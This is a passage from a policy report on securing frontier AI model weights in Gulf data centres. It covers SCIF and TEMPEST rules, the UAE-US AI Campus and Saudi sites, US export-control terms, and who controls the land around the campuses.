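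If the limit is a share of the hall's materials, random selection could supply 2,500 tonnes in Category II and 3,500 in Category III. The rest would have to come by other routes, such as secure shipment from the United States. In both categories the company can exceed the limit by inspecting items individually, but inspecting thousands of tonnes that way would be slow.

**Access.** Weights on running machines count most naturally as open storage, because the operator can't lock 2,000 racks in a safe overnight, so both halls would need cleared Americans present around the clock. In Category II, the head of the agency would also have to certify that open storage was essential to the mission. At a private company, that decision might go to the chief executive, who would have an obvious interest in approving it.

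In both cases, American guards with Secret-level clearances control every vehicle and pedestrian entrance during construction. Local guards can search people and bags under the Americans' supervision but cannot enter the site unescorted. A host-country partner could help provide security without gaining free access to the site.

On these assumptions, the lower rating relaxes the requirements less than the category names suggest. It makes finish workers easier to find, eases the limit on materials and removes the certification, but the facility still needs the American workforce, the guards and the permanent cleared staff.

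Some other choices could matter more than the category. In all three categories, converting an existing hall that nobody had controlled to government standards would require an inspection for listening devices. The specification links such conversions to "maximum demolition", so builders might have to strip the interior first. The company could also build a Category III hall to Category II standards in case the rating rose later, whereas a government agency would need a waiver to exceed a standard.

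The TEMPEST rules apply separately. If the Category III location were also a low threat environment and the owner treated the weights as secret, the 200-metre condition could require a review. The ground within 200 metres of this hall covers about 25 hectares, and whether the owner can find out who occupies it depends on who controls the land around the campus.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, or about $75 million to $215 million for the hall. The range does not distinguish between categories, and bringing an American workforce to the Gulf would add to the cost, but the computers inside would probably cost billions.

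### Which rules scale badly

Fisher notes that most secure areas look like ordinary offices, conference rooms and laboratories. But Area Development counts data centres and entire buildings among SCIFs, so size alone does not rule out a computing hall. The difficulty comes from particular rules that seem to have been written for rooms.

The specification's storage rules rely heavily on approved safes, which suit paper and removable drives. Even a SCIF that operates continuously must be able to put all its material into safes or, in Category I, into a vault. Running servers cannot be put into safes, so a server hall can comply only if the whole hall is built as a vault or the accrediting official accepts a substitute such as encryption. The standard concrete vault has walls, floor and ceiling eight inches thick, so the ceiling alone would take about 4,000 cubic metres of reinforced concrete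 for this hall.

Cooling causes a similar problem. Any vent or duct through the perimeter with an opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of office paper, needs bars or a grille unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. Each set of bars also needs an inspection hatch. An office may have a few such ducts, but an air-cooled hall would need far more and larger ones. Liquid cooling reduces the need for airflow, but metal pipes through the wall may need grounding or a non-conductive section.

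The centre also recommends that electrical utilities enter a SCIF at a single point, which makes them easier to inspect and filter. But operators of large data centres usually want separate supply routes so that one fault does not stop the whole hall, and at 200 megawatts a single entry would be a serious weakness. An accrediting official could approve several protected entries, although each would be another place to guard and test.

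The definition of finish work is also based on offices. It mentions wallboard, chair rails and floorboards, but not racks, power distribution or coolant pipes. Under a narrow reading, painters in a Category II hall would need a top secret clearance, but workers installing pipes beside the computers might not. A company borrowing the rule would do better to apply it to anyone who works close enough to the machines to hide a device. That would raise the number of people who need vetting well above the 300 assumed earlier.

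A large compute hall is also harder to search than an empty meeting room. An unexplained transmission or an extra wire stands out in the room, but a hidden device in a hall with 2,000 racks could sit among thousands of legitimate cables and electronic parts. The inspection rule does not adjust for floor area, so the company would have to decide how much to search before the computers arrived and how often to search again afterwards.

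The TEMPEST review has the same problem with measurement. NSTISSC tells the CTTA to judge how much information a facility handles by counting pages, messages and screens at each level of classification. Those units mean little for a set of weights, which may be a single file copied across a hall. Counting the places where the weights or their encryption keys exist in readable form would be more useful.

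Rules about gates, guards and background checks scale better than construction rules, because a company can meet them by hiring more people. The company could also apply the strictest construction rules to a small room that held only the encryption keys. That would be close to the kind of room the rules were written for, but it would not protect the weights while the model was running, because machines throughout the hall would then hold the decrypted weights.

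## The campuses, their owners and the security terms agreed

Outside Abu Dhabi, contractors have put up two data-centre buildings of 100 megawatts each, with the same combined capacity as the hypothetical hall in the previous section. An official rating such a site would want to know who owns it, who works there, what the machines will hold and what the host country has promised about security. Companies and governments have disclosed a fair amount about ownership and plans, much less about security conditions, and almost nothing about where the most valuable model weights will be stored.

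### The UAE-US AI Campus

The UAE-US AI Campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first project within it. Press reports often confuse the two. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), everything beyond Stargate UAE was still only planned in late October 2026.

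The presidents of the UAE and the US unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), gives the area as 10 square miles (about 26 square kilometres). *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives 19.2 square kilometres and applies the minister's $30 billion to all 5 gigawatts. Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt alone, which is more plausible because the chips for 5 gigawatts would probably cost far more.

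If the 26-square-kilometre campus were square, each side would be about 5.1 kilometres long, and a hall in the middle would stand some 2.5 kilometres from the fence. That is well beyond the 200 metres that can trigger a TEMPEST review in a low threat environment. But this distance only helps against collectors outside the fence, and many tenants, suppliers and contractors will be inside it.

G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Decoder reports that G42 is funding Stargate UAE and that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. The Commerce Department says the campus's computing is for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud services) and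 other approved cloud providers.

This ownership matters to a rating even if nobody has bad intentions, because the host's national security adviser controls the company building the site. At most foreign sites, a host intelligence service that wanted access would have to persuade or compel a private landlord.

Construction is also largely under Emirati control. The contractor, ALEC, belongs to the Investment Corporation of Dubai, the emirate's state investment company. Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* reported in February 2026 that, according to ALEC, the structures were up and mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way.

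The SCIF specification does not bind this campus, but the first two buildings already fail to meet its requirement for American builders, whatever the UAE's threat rating. An owner who later wanted to bring one of them up to the standard would probably have to treat the work as a conversion, which requires a search for listening devices.

Within about a year of the announcement, the developer Khazna Data Centers had enclosed both 100-megawatt buildings, put equipment on the roofs and begun installation inside, according to its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), published on 13 August. He expected to hand over capacity to customers during 2026. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had already said in May that the first advanced chips were in the country. In late October,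 though, The National still described the first 200 megawatts as due "this year" and could not establish how far the work had gone. As of late 2026, the site therefore appears close to opening, but there is no public confirmation that it is serving customers.

The rest of the campus may not be built on a single site. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war with Iran (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead. Officials were considering underground halls, as well as mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

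Dispersing the halls would complicate a rating, because the SCIF specification's nearest-city rule would apply to each site separately. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, and a hall in Ras Al Khaimah would be nearer to Dubai than to Abu Dhabi. If the SETL includes both cities and rates them differently, halls in the same project could fall under different construction rules. Each new site would also have its own neighbours to assess.

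Two of Reuters' sources placed the original site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Foreign intelligence services presumably watch the base already, so some may have people and receivers in the area. American security staff at the base may watch for such activity, but their job is to protect the base, and no public document gives them any duty towards the campus.

### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

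Humain, the Saudi counterpart to G42, is backed by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia AI chips, and Business Recorder reported that it would develop data centres with Elon Musk's xAI, including one of 500 megawatts. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, a digest of press reports, names xAI as that site's first customer. It also describes a commitment from the chipmaker AMD that could need up to a gigawatt of power by 2030.

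These plans do not show which halls Humain is running in late 2026, and the announced totals are a poor guide to what is in place. The US licence of November 2025 covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about 6 percent of the 600,000 that Humain wanted. Humain could have won further approvals since then.

As in the UAE, the state backs the owner, and an American company would be the first large tenant, but the location is less specific. The United States has an embassy in Riyadh and consulates in Jeddah and Dhahran, on opposite sides of the country. If the State Department's list includes all three cities, the rating that applies would depend on where Humain builds.

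### Norway, the United Kingdom and India

Large AI projects with American customers are also planned in countries where the state has a smaller ownership role. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a site of about 230 megawatts near Narvik. The British data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian investment group Aker were to build and own it.

OpenAI's British project was to begin at Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, with up to 8,000 Nvidia processors in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. It was meant to serve finance, national security and other uses that require processing inside the country. In India, Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, with the data-centre company AdaniConneX and the telecommunications company Airtel. All these plans date from 2025, and the tenants and schedules may have changed since.

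Private ownership puts a company between the host's intelligence service and the machines, though a government can often compel a company to cooperate. A host's friendship with Washington doesn't settle whether it might collect emanations. Cryptome read Norway's name, with a question mark, on the 1995 list of countries that might. National security work at the British project could bring in the United Kingdom's own rules on emanations, but those rules would protect British information, and any benefit to an American tenant in the next hall might be incidental.

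### What Washington and Abu Dhabi promised

The campus is based on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a May 2025 framework between the two governments. The Commerce Department's announcement briefly summarizes the security terms. The UAE commits to preventing diversion of the technology and controlling access to it, and the two governments will work together on "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the computing power. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology".

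The White House said at the time that the UAE had also committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to those of the United States. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in America.

The Commerce Department's announcement does not mention emanations, the land around the campus or nearby equipment. Its language about diversion probably does not cover them either. Diversion means that controlled technology reaches someone who is not permitted to have it, for example when a trader resells chips to a Chinese company or a customer hides its true owner. Someone across the road could record a hall's emanations without taking a chip or renting computing time, even if the UAE kept every promise in the announcement.

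The pledge on regulations has a similar limit. The TEMPEST rules do not cover commercial data centres even in the United States, so an Emirati law that copied American law exactly might not cover emanations either.

### From chip licences to a list of approved companies

Export licences gave Washington more specific control, because the Commerce Department could attach conditions to each shipment. Microsoft, which runs its own data centres in the UAE, received licences under President Biden and again in September 2025. The earlier licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model often used as a yardstick, and the later ones allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft says that the earlier licences carried strong conditions on cybersecurity and national security, and that the later ones required updated and stringent safeguards. In Semafor's *Microsoft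 says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), the company's president, Brad Smith, also included physical security among the requirements.

Microsoft also has an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with G42. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, drafted in consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards in areas that include physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks. Microsoft does not specify the physical security standards, which could be ordinary rules for fences, locks and guards or something closer to the SCIF specification. Only the latter would be likely to cover emanations.

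The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) adds that the department was discussing the requirements with both companies and would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours more AI partnerships in the Gulf, called the condition a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements.

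The government then largely replaced licences for the UAE with a list of approved recipients and end users. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July 2026, advanced chips bound for the UAE still generally need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are approved. UAE government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies do not qualify automatically. Mondaq's legal analysis, *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, names the approved American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Their subsidiaries are also approved.

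G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list provisionally. They have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies", which the rule's preamble does not define, or to apply for approval in the ordinary way. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would assess an application against US national security and foreign policy interests, and would consider the applicant's track record and ability to comply. According to Mondaq, the bureau consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and reviews requests within 30 days.

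When every shipment needed a licence, the government had a regular opportunity to ask for protection against emanations, through shielding, a survey or control of the nearby land. Since the change, an approved company can import chips without that negotiation. Approvals on the list can be limited in scope, which leaves some room for conditions, and G42's deadline is the most obvious time to add them. Thirty days would be a short time to survey a site this size, so the bureau would have to start well before April.

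American companies on the list can now also use a broader licence exception to bring in security equipment for data centres. BIS gives thermal imaging cameras as an example. These can help guards find an intruder, but they are of little use against a passive receiver in a building that the guards cannot enter.

| Terms | What is public | Mention of emanations, surrounding land or nearby equipment |
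|---|---|---|
| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | Government summaries | None in the Commerce announcement |
| Microsoft's licences | Microsoft's description | None; refers to safeguards in general |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Microsoft's description | None; refers to physical security in general |
| G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 | Number of chips and a one-line condition | None in that condition |
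| UAE export rule, July 2026 | Full text | None in the preamble, where BIS explains the rule |

The confidential terms may cover emanations even though the public summaries do not mention them. A licence condition on emanations would be sensitive for the same reason as the country ratings, so officials might deliberately leave it out of a press release. Still, almost everything officials have chosen to explain involves diversion to China, and it is reasonable to think that this concern also dominates the unpublished terms.

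Fewer security terms are public for Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department refers to a US-Saudi AI partnership agreement, but its chip statement includes only one security condition, which applies to both Humain and G42. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other state in the Middle East has the UAE's new export status. Humain's chips therefore presumably still need licences, which would give Washington a regular opportunity to review exports to Saudi Arabia that it has partly given up in the UAE.

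A newer rule applies to data centres in both countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* describes an interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going into any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China and certain other states more than a set amount of computing power, roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100s. Operators must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. These checks could make it harder for a hostile service to enter a campus by posing as a tenant, but they would not cover the neighbours, who are not customers.

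### Whether frontier weights will be there

*Introducing Stargate UAE* does not say whether the cluster will store the weights of OpenAI's most advanced models, or whether it will train models or only serve users. It says the UAE will be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and that the cluster could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius. The Commerce Department also describes low-latency services for nearby users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first gigawatt could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

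All of this suggests that the chips will be used more to serve models than to train them. The revised plan would also favor serving, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together, and the plan would spread them across a network of smaller sites. The first gigawatt could still be large enough for serious training if it stays in one place.

Microsoft has been more explicit about its own data centres in the UAE, which are not part of Stargate. It says it uses its chips there "to provide access to advanced AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers" and itself. If the models run on those chips, commercially valuable weights are already in the country. The wording leaves a little doubt about whether they do, because a cloud company can also route some requests to a data centre elsewhere, and Microsoft does not list which model versions it holds locally.

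The risk from emanations differs less between serving and training than it might seem. A hall that only serves users still has decrypted weights on its running machines, and a busy service may run many copies at once. Training would add other secrets, such as the company's methods and unfinished versions of the next model, which a spy might value more than a model already on sale. Serving exposes what users type, which in the UAE could include government business.

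A company could limit the loss by sending only older or smaller models abroad. No one commits to this in the statements above. Ellison's phrase "most advanced models" suggests the opposite, although he was describing what the capacity could do, not which weights OpenAI would send.

### The case for and against trusting the arrangement

Al Otaiba has been the partnership's most visible advocate. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that it set a "new 'Gold Standard' for securing AI models, chips, data and access". In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), he said the UAE was "all in on American tech" and not hedging, and pointed to $1.4 trillion in promised investment in the United States over ten years.

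BIS makes a related argument in the July rule, citing close military and commercial ties, the UAE's part in the American campaign against Iran, and an Emirati system for controlling strategic trade. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to work with local authorities.

This argument rests on self-interest as well as goodwill, because the UAE needs a steady supply of American chips and could put that supply at risk if its own services were discovered collecting signals from American tenants. Discovery appears to matter in the released fragments of the TEMPEST ratings, so a US assessor might give the argument some weight. It would weaken the case against the host but not against third-country services, which have no Emirati chip supply to lose. An ambassador's speech is also weak evidence of what an intelligence service does.

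Opponents have focused on China and on how Washington reached its decision. Semafor reports that earlier administrations held back because they feared American technology could leak to China through the UAE. G42's past dealings with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei were part of that history. BIS acknowledges the risk that smuggling networks will exploit the UAE's position as a trading hub, and cites it as a reason for keeping an officer there.

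Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the July rule after BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. She called for Lutnick to testify about the rule's possible risks to national security. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency from a firm linked to President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. If commercial interests did influence the rule, a place on the approved list would be weaker evidence that officials had examined a company's security. Even without that influence, approval is a judgement about companies and exports, and nobody has claimed that it involved a survey of the campus for emanations.

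The Middle East Institute's complaint about vague requirements is the most useful of these for a tenant, because the problem can be fixed. A company deciding whether to send its model weights to the Gulf needs to know which protections the licence already requires and which it would have to add at its own expense. Publishing the headings of the requirements, without the details, would provide much of that information and reveal little to an adversary.

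### Iranian attacks and technical threat

The campuses are also at risk of military attack. After US and Israeli airstrikes began a war with Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said drones had struck the two UAE sites directly, causing structural damage and disrupting their power. Its cloud services in the region had not fully recovered in September. Khazna says all its data centres kept working.

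Iran's armed forces then threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April they issued a video with what they said was a map of the site, under the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed.

None of this is evidence of technical threat, which the State Department rates separately from political violence and terrorism. A country under bombardment could have a low technical rating, while a peaceful capital with many foreign embassies could have a critical one. Satellite photographs of a large construction site can supply the coordinates needed for a missile attack, but someone collecting emanations has to get much closer and usually stay longer. Iran's map shows that it was looking for the campus, but not that it had anyone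 nearby.

An attack on a campus could also weaken its security. If American staff had to leave, a data hall that relied on having cleared Americans present around the clock would lose one of its main protections while the machines and model weights remained inside. Emergency repairs would also bring in workers and replacement parts, with little time to check either.

Some defences against attack would also help against collection. Rock and thick concrete weaken radio signals, so an underground hall should radiate less to the outside, although its cables and pipes would still need filtering or grounding. Jammers, which Reuters reports the UAE plans to install against drones, are powerful radio transmitters and could be a reason to examine a campus for leaking signals. New Zealand's rules, for example, treat a transmitter in or beside a facility as relevant to whether an agency there needs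 an emanation assessment.

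## Who controls the land around the campus

Even a well-shielded hall may leak some signal, and the remaining risk depends on who can get close enough to collect it. The surrounding ground counts as inspectable space if it passes either of NSTISSC's tests, distance or legal authority. A campus on 26 square kilometres of desert seems likely to pass the distance test, although the legible text of the released instruction gives no standard distance. A foreign company usually has little legal authority outside its own fence.

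### How much distance helps

The 2.5 kilometres between the fence and a hall at the centre of a square UAE-US AI Campus would weaken any signal travelling through the air. In free space, with nothing to absorb or reflect a signal, its power spreads over a growing sphere and falls with the square of the distance. Engineers express the loss in decibels:

$$L = 20\log_{10}\left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)$$

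Here $d_1$ is the nearer distance and $d_2$ the farther one. Taking 200 metres, the distance in the TEMPEST review rule, as the nearer one gives

$$20\log_{10}\left(\frac{2500}{200}\right) \approx 22 \text{ decibels.}$$

A collector at the fence would receive about 1/156 of the signal power available at 200 metres. Researchers have read a GPU's activity from 6 metres away, and the signal at the fence would be roughly 170,000 times weaker than at that range, a loss of about 52 decibels.

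These reductions are large, but they do not establish that the fence is far enough away, because the formula gives only the relative drop in signal strength. Whether the remaining signal is too weak to use depends on how strongly the hall radiates, how much radio noise there is at the fence and what equipment the collector has. How strongly a data-centre hall radiates is not publicly known.

A collector can also recover much of the loss. At 1 gigahertz, a dish about 1.6 metres across has roughly 22 decibels of gain over an antenna that receives equally from all directions. Averaging about 156 recordings would help as much if the computers repeated the same operation and the collector could align the recordings.

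The free-space formula also leaves out the hall's own walls and the buildings around it, which would absorb some of the signal, so the actual loss could be well above 22 decibels. However, the formula does not apply to signals that leave along a cable or pipe.

The choice of boundary matters at least as much as the physics. A tenant that controls only its own plot cannot count the rest of the campus as protected ground. The table assumes that each plot is square with the hall as a point at its centre, and that land is divided in proportion to power.

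| Land the tenant controls | Distance from hall to boundary | Signal at boundary compared with 200 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 5-gigawatt campus | 2,500 metres | 22 decibels weaker |
| 1-gigawatt plot | 1,140 metres | 15 decibels weaker |
| 200-megawatt plot | 510 metres | 8 decibels weaker |
| Narrow strip around the hall | 50 metres | 12 decibels stronger |

The centre is the point farthest from the fence. Halls spread evenly over the square would be about 850 metres from the nearest side on average, and about 15 percent of the campus lies within 200 metres of the fence. Dispersing the campus would shorten these distances further. If the UAE built 25 sites of 200 megawatts at the same density, each would resemble the third row of the table. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the dispersal plan as not yet final.

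Twenty-five halls like the hypothetical one described earlier, each with 200 metres of clear ground on every side, would take up about a quarter of the campus, even if they shared none of that ground. The planners could therefore give each tenant a wide belt of its own, if the tenant had the right to keep others off it.

### Whose authority counts

NSTISSC's definition of inspectable space requires only that legal authority "exists", without specifying who must hold it. A sensible test is whether whoever holds it would use it on the operator's behalf, and soon enough to matter, since a receiver in a parked van can be gone before a patrol arrives. If anyone's authority counted, the whole of the UAE could be inspectable space, because the Emirati state can presumably authorize a search anywhere on its territory. That would be absurd when the host's own intelligence service might be the one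 collecting the signals. But the operator's authority can't be the only kind that counts, because inside the United States the police would normally do the searching.

Under Annex B, the CTTA has to determine how much authority exists to inspect or remove people who could exploit emanations. It also has to consider the number of guards and their hours, the control of parking and adjacent areas, and the procedures for cleaners, vending-machine staff and the people who maintain telephone and power lines. People with a routine reason to be near a building are a more realistic worry than strangers.

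The UAE campus meets some of these criteria better than others, though this is an inference from public information, not an official assessment. The US Department of Commerce named G42 as the builder but did not name a landowner in its announcement. Emirati authorities police the land whoever owns it. An American operator could presumably require people to be searched before entering its own plot, but its guards would have no police powers on the road outside unless Emirati law or an agreement granted them.

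Control over who else moves in is just as important. The Commerce Department's customer limits cover who can use the machines but not who can occupy the next building. Plans for the campus include a science park, where researchers and visiting companies would presumably come and go more freely than in a data hall. Each Stargate UAE partner may also bring contractors. The public terms give no American tenant a veto over its neighbours.

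A Saudi site could have the same problem in a denser setting. Humain and the data-centre company DataVolt are jointly developing 100 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, as part of a 360-megawatt first phase. DataVolt's whole campus may reach 1.5 gigawatts, according to The National's *Accenture and AWS step up Middle East push into cloud and AI* (2026). Humain would then be one of several occupants, in a city whose factory and port operators have their own reasons to admit people. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain, according to EnterpriseAM's *Offset growth*.

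Washington could use G42 and Core42's April 2027 deadline to ask for search rights around the campus. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) treats that deadline as a test of the Gulf's control over its own AI construction. Until the United States obtains those rights, its control of the chip supply gives the host a reason to cooperate, but American inspectors would still need someone local to let them into neighbouring buildings.

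### What the US checklist would ask

The *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*, a form from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), turns these concerns into questions about a particular site. A commercial campus does not have to complete it, but most of the questions are easy to apply to one.

The first is about the kind of land the facility stands on. An applicant on a military base, in a government-controlled area or on a campus "solely controlled by your company" with a 24-hour guard force has to give the distance from the building to the nearest boundary, and to the boundary in each of the four compass directions. Any other applicant has to give the distance from the SCIF to the nearest limit of its inspectable space. A company with no CTTA could not give that distance, since only the CTTA can set the limit.

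"Solely controlled" is a hard standard for a tenant to meet. OpenAI could not truthfully claim sole control of a campus that G42 builds and leads, however many guards patrol it. G42 might be able to claim it, but the same map would then show large distances to a fence guarded by a company that the host's national security adviser controls. An American tenant should therefore answer for its own plot rather than the whole campus.

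The form also has a question about any areas within 100 metres that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control, if the facility's staff cannot readily enter them. The 100-metre zone around the hypothetical hall covers about 9 hectares. Almost every neighbour in Abu Dhabi would be foreign from an American point of view, so access is the more useful part of the question. Staff can walk down a public street and look at the parked cars, but they may need permission to enter a contractor's yard on the same campus.

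If the US government does not control all of a multi-storey building, the applicant must name the occupants of the other spaces on the same floor and of the floors above and below. It must also list any non-government organization on the other side of a shared wall. A tenant that rents one data hall in a larger building could own every machine in its hall and still have another occupant's equipment a few centimetres away, and the 2.5 kilometres to the campus fence would not protect it from that neighbour.

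### Which legal instruments reach the ground

Several kinds of agreement could improve a tenant's position, but most were designed to protect data or a building, and they leave the surrounding land under the host's control.

| Instrument | Data | Premises | Surrounding ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lease | Only through separate contract terms | Yes, subject to host law | Only land included in the lease |
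| Bilateral agreement | If the text covers it | If the text covers it | If the text covers it |
| Status-of-forces agreement | Not its main purpose | Usually, for bases the force occupies | Usually by arrangement with the host |
| Diplomatic premises | Yes, for the mission's archives | Yes | Host must protect the mission, which gains no right to search |
| Data embassy | Yes | Depends on the agreement | Not normally |

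A lease is the simplest of these and probably underrated. It can include a belt of empty land around the hall and give the tenant the right to exclude visitors and remove anything left there. The tenant could then search the belt without asking the landlord. But a lease binds only the parties that sign it, so it cannot stop the police from entering where local law allows them to. The tenant should also check for clauses that let the landlord enter for maintenance or run new cables across the belt.

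An agreement between the two governments could go further. It could let American inspectors search a defined zone outside the leased land without notice, require the host's police to hold a suspicious vehicle until the inspectors arrived, and give the tenant's government a say over new neighbours. Hosts might resist a foreign power searching their land and offer joint patrols instead. Joint patrols would help against a third country's intelligence service, but if the host itself were spying, its officers would know when each patrol was due and could remove the receiver beforehand.

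Status-of-forces agreements set out the legal position of one country's troops in another. The NATO agreement of 1951 lets a visiting force police the camps and other premises it occupies by agreement. Outside them, its military police can act only under arrangements with the host, and only as far as necessary to keep order among the force's own members. Searching a neighbour's van for a receiver would be hard to justify under that power. The NATO agreement does not apply to the Gulf, and a commercial data centre is not a military force, so Washington would need a separate agreement to give a campus even these powers.

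If a campus had diplomatic status, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 would bar the host's agents from entering its premises, including the land that goes with the buildings, without the consent of the head of the mission. The host would also have a special duty to protect the premises against intrusion or damage. But a passive receiver across the street neither enters nor damages anything, and the convention would give the mission no power to search for it. American embassies have the same gap in their protection, although they have more experience dealing with it.

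A commercial campus would struggle to qualify as embassy premises in any case, because the convention covers premises used for the purposes of a mission, such as representing a government and negotiating with the host. Running a chatbot for paying customers is hard to fit within those purposes. The United States could perhaps place a small government computing hall inside an embassy compound, but it could not turn 26 square kilometres of mostly private computing into an embassy simply by declaring it one.

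### Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia has proposed a much broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law. The kingdom's communications regulator, CST (2025), opened the draft for public comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025.

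The draft provides for three kinds of hub. One of these, the private hub, would host data for a foreign government's sole use. That government would run it under its own laws and receive immunities for the hub's "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. A bilateral agreement would set the extent of these immunities. Saudi authorities could enter the hub only to deal with critical threats such as fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell (2025) in *KSA*.

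An extended hub would let a private operator host services under a foreign country's law. The operator and the foreign government would each need an agreement with the Saudi authorities, and the government would have to guarantee the operator's compliance. This arrangement looks like the closest fit for an American AI company that wants its government's backing. The hub's physical protection is uncertain, however. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds that the draft implies similar privileges for extended hubs but does not clearly grant them.

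A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run the third kind, a virtual hub. Foreign law would govern the customers' content, but CMS lists no immunities for the building or staff. Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state. The change in governing law would make no practical difference to someone collecting intelligence from outside the campus wall.

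Even a private hub's protection would probably not extend to the surrounding land, because the draft defines a hub as a data centre or a clearly separated part of one. If a hub occupied one hall in a shared building, its protection could end at an internal wall. None of the law firms' summaries describes a right to search neighbouring land or to approve the neighbours. A bilateral agreement could add such a right, but it would come from the agreement rather than from data embassy status.

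The host could also withdraw the protection, because the Council of Ministers could end any arrangement if diplomatic relations ended or to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. Pinsent Masons reports that the law would continue to apply for 120 days after termination, or for any longer period set in the notice, while customers moved their data. An operator could erase model weights much faster than that, but only while it still controlled the machines. Moving 2,000 racks to another country in four months would be considerably harder.

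The proposal does not appear to be law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide available in May 2026, says that the draft "has not been enacted to date". DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, omits it from a table of new AI and data instruments, but this is weak evidence because the table concentrates on measures from the preceding months.

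Saudi Arabia has, however, put rules into force for a special economic zone for cloud computing. Companies licensed there are exempt from the ordinary laws on companies, commercial registration and trade names, but Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones* (2026) says they remain subject to Saudi law more generally. The exemptions could make it easier to set up a data-centre company, but they do not give its guards police powers.

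### Whether a guarded campus is safer than a city site

A data hall in a city may have flats, offices or an embassy within 200 metres, and the operator cannot search any of them. On a large campus, a stranger's van would be easier to notice, and a guard could stop it at the gate. The extra distance also weakens signals that travel through the air. A large, guarded campus is therefore probably the better choice against a third country's intelligence service that has no help from the host.

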